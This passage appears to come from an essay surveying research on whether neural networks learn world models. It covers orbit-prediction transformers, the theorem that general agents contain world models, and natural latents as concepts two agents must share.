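A model can also predict well without finding the law behind its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. Johannes Kepler similarly described orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity.

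To test whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, the team trained it further on a few examples in which the right answer was the gravitational force on a planet. A model given few examples has to rely on its existing assumptions, so its predictions for other cases reveal those assumptions. A transformer that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have generalised correctly, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the team searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each subset of the data.

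Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with the board game Othello. Their models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, rather than by the full state of the board. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts this, because only the legal moves matter for predicting the next move.

The orbit test may be somewhat unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass of a light planet hardly affects its orbit, so encoding it would hardly improve a network's predictions of position. Kepler's ellipses are also a real regularity, and the transformer may have captured something similar. The result is therefore evidence against inferring from good predictions that a network has learned the underlying law, but not against the view that this network learned something true.

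*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why even a transformer trained on 20 billion tokens failed to learn gravitational forces. It argues that inductive biases, a network's built-in preferences among possible solutions, guide which world model it learns. If so, networks with the same preferences could agree on an incorrect law of gravity.

### What a general agent must encode

Some kinds of success require a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can pursue many goals, each made up of several steps, in a world with a finite number of states. The paper defines a world model as a table, accurate to within some error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

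The theorem covers agents that achieve every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success. Anyone who can set such an agent goals and observe its choices can recover each probability with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that a door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. A researcher gives the agent the goal of either pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or pressing a blue button and then having it open more than k times. A perfect agent presses blue if k is 29 or less and red if k is 30 or more, so the value of k at which it changes buttons reveals the probability. For an imperfect agent with δ = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.068 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0068 for goals of 10,001 steps.

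The proof assumes that the agent observes the complete state of the world and doesn't choose at random, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. In an experiment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues also recovered the probabilities with a low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals. A second theorem shows that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate results, since their choices may provide no information about the probabilities. The Othello models similarly learned to predict only the next move, although predicting a move isn't the same as pursuing a goal.

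The theorem favours a single world model for agents that are competent at all goals in the same world. But recovering the probability for the door requires goals that involve it, and an agent without such goals need not know how often the door opens. Agents with different ranges of goals can therefore have different partial models, as the Umwelt hypothesis holds. The table also doesn't determine which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

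The theorem implies little about alignment scores, because it concerns information in an agent's behaviour, and two agents could encode the same probabilities in very different geometries. It also takes the list of states as given, so it can't show that agents would divide the world into the same states.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe the complete state, as long as δ is below one half. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. The agent must therefore know the probabilities to choose well, even if it can't tell afterwards whether it succeeded. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

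That exception matters for comparing the two hypotheses because a language model's basic training scores its predictions of text, not of the events the text describes. The theorem would support the Platonic hypothesis more directly if training rewarded success in the world itself, including parts the system can't sense.

### Concepts that survive translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents must share a concept even if they divide the world up differently. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables. Each agent's variable accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable, whatever it is, determines hers. She has this guarantee if and only if her variable Λ meets two conditions:

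mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about one observation from the other. Redundancy means that she can determine Λ from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two distant portions of the gas. Alice can determine the temperature from either portion, and once she knows it, the details of one portion don't help her predict the details of the other.

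Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable must be computable from each one alone. The two conditions are also sufficient, because anything that can be computed from each observation alone can be computed from a variable that accounts for everything the observations have in common.

Felt warmth translates less well. In an experiment that Ramidi and Scharp describe, room-temperature water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to a hand that has been in hot water. The water's temperature is the same for both hands, but the sensation depends on where each hand was before. Natural latents therefore offer one way to distinguish concepts that come from the world from those that come from the observer.

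Such variables don't always exist, and the interesting examples are usually approximate, which the theorem allows. Wentworth and Lorell also describe someone who flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's exact bias accounts for everything the batches have in common, but neither batch can be used to work it out exactly. Unless the coin is nearly fair, either batch is enough to tell which side usually comes up. Any model that accounts for the link between the batches must therefore contain that coarser fact, at least approximately. This resembles the agreement between vision and language models on broad groupings.

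The result supports a shared core of concepts rather than one complete world model. It guarantees that Bob's variable determines Alice's, but the translation may be complicated, so their representations could still have a low alignment score. It also requires both agents to predict the same observations in the same way and to agree on how to divide them into parts. A tick and a person don't meet this requirement for most of what the person can see. Even two agents with identical senses may not meet it if one never learns to predict observations it has no use for.
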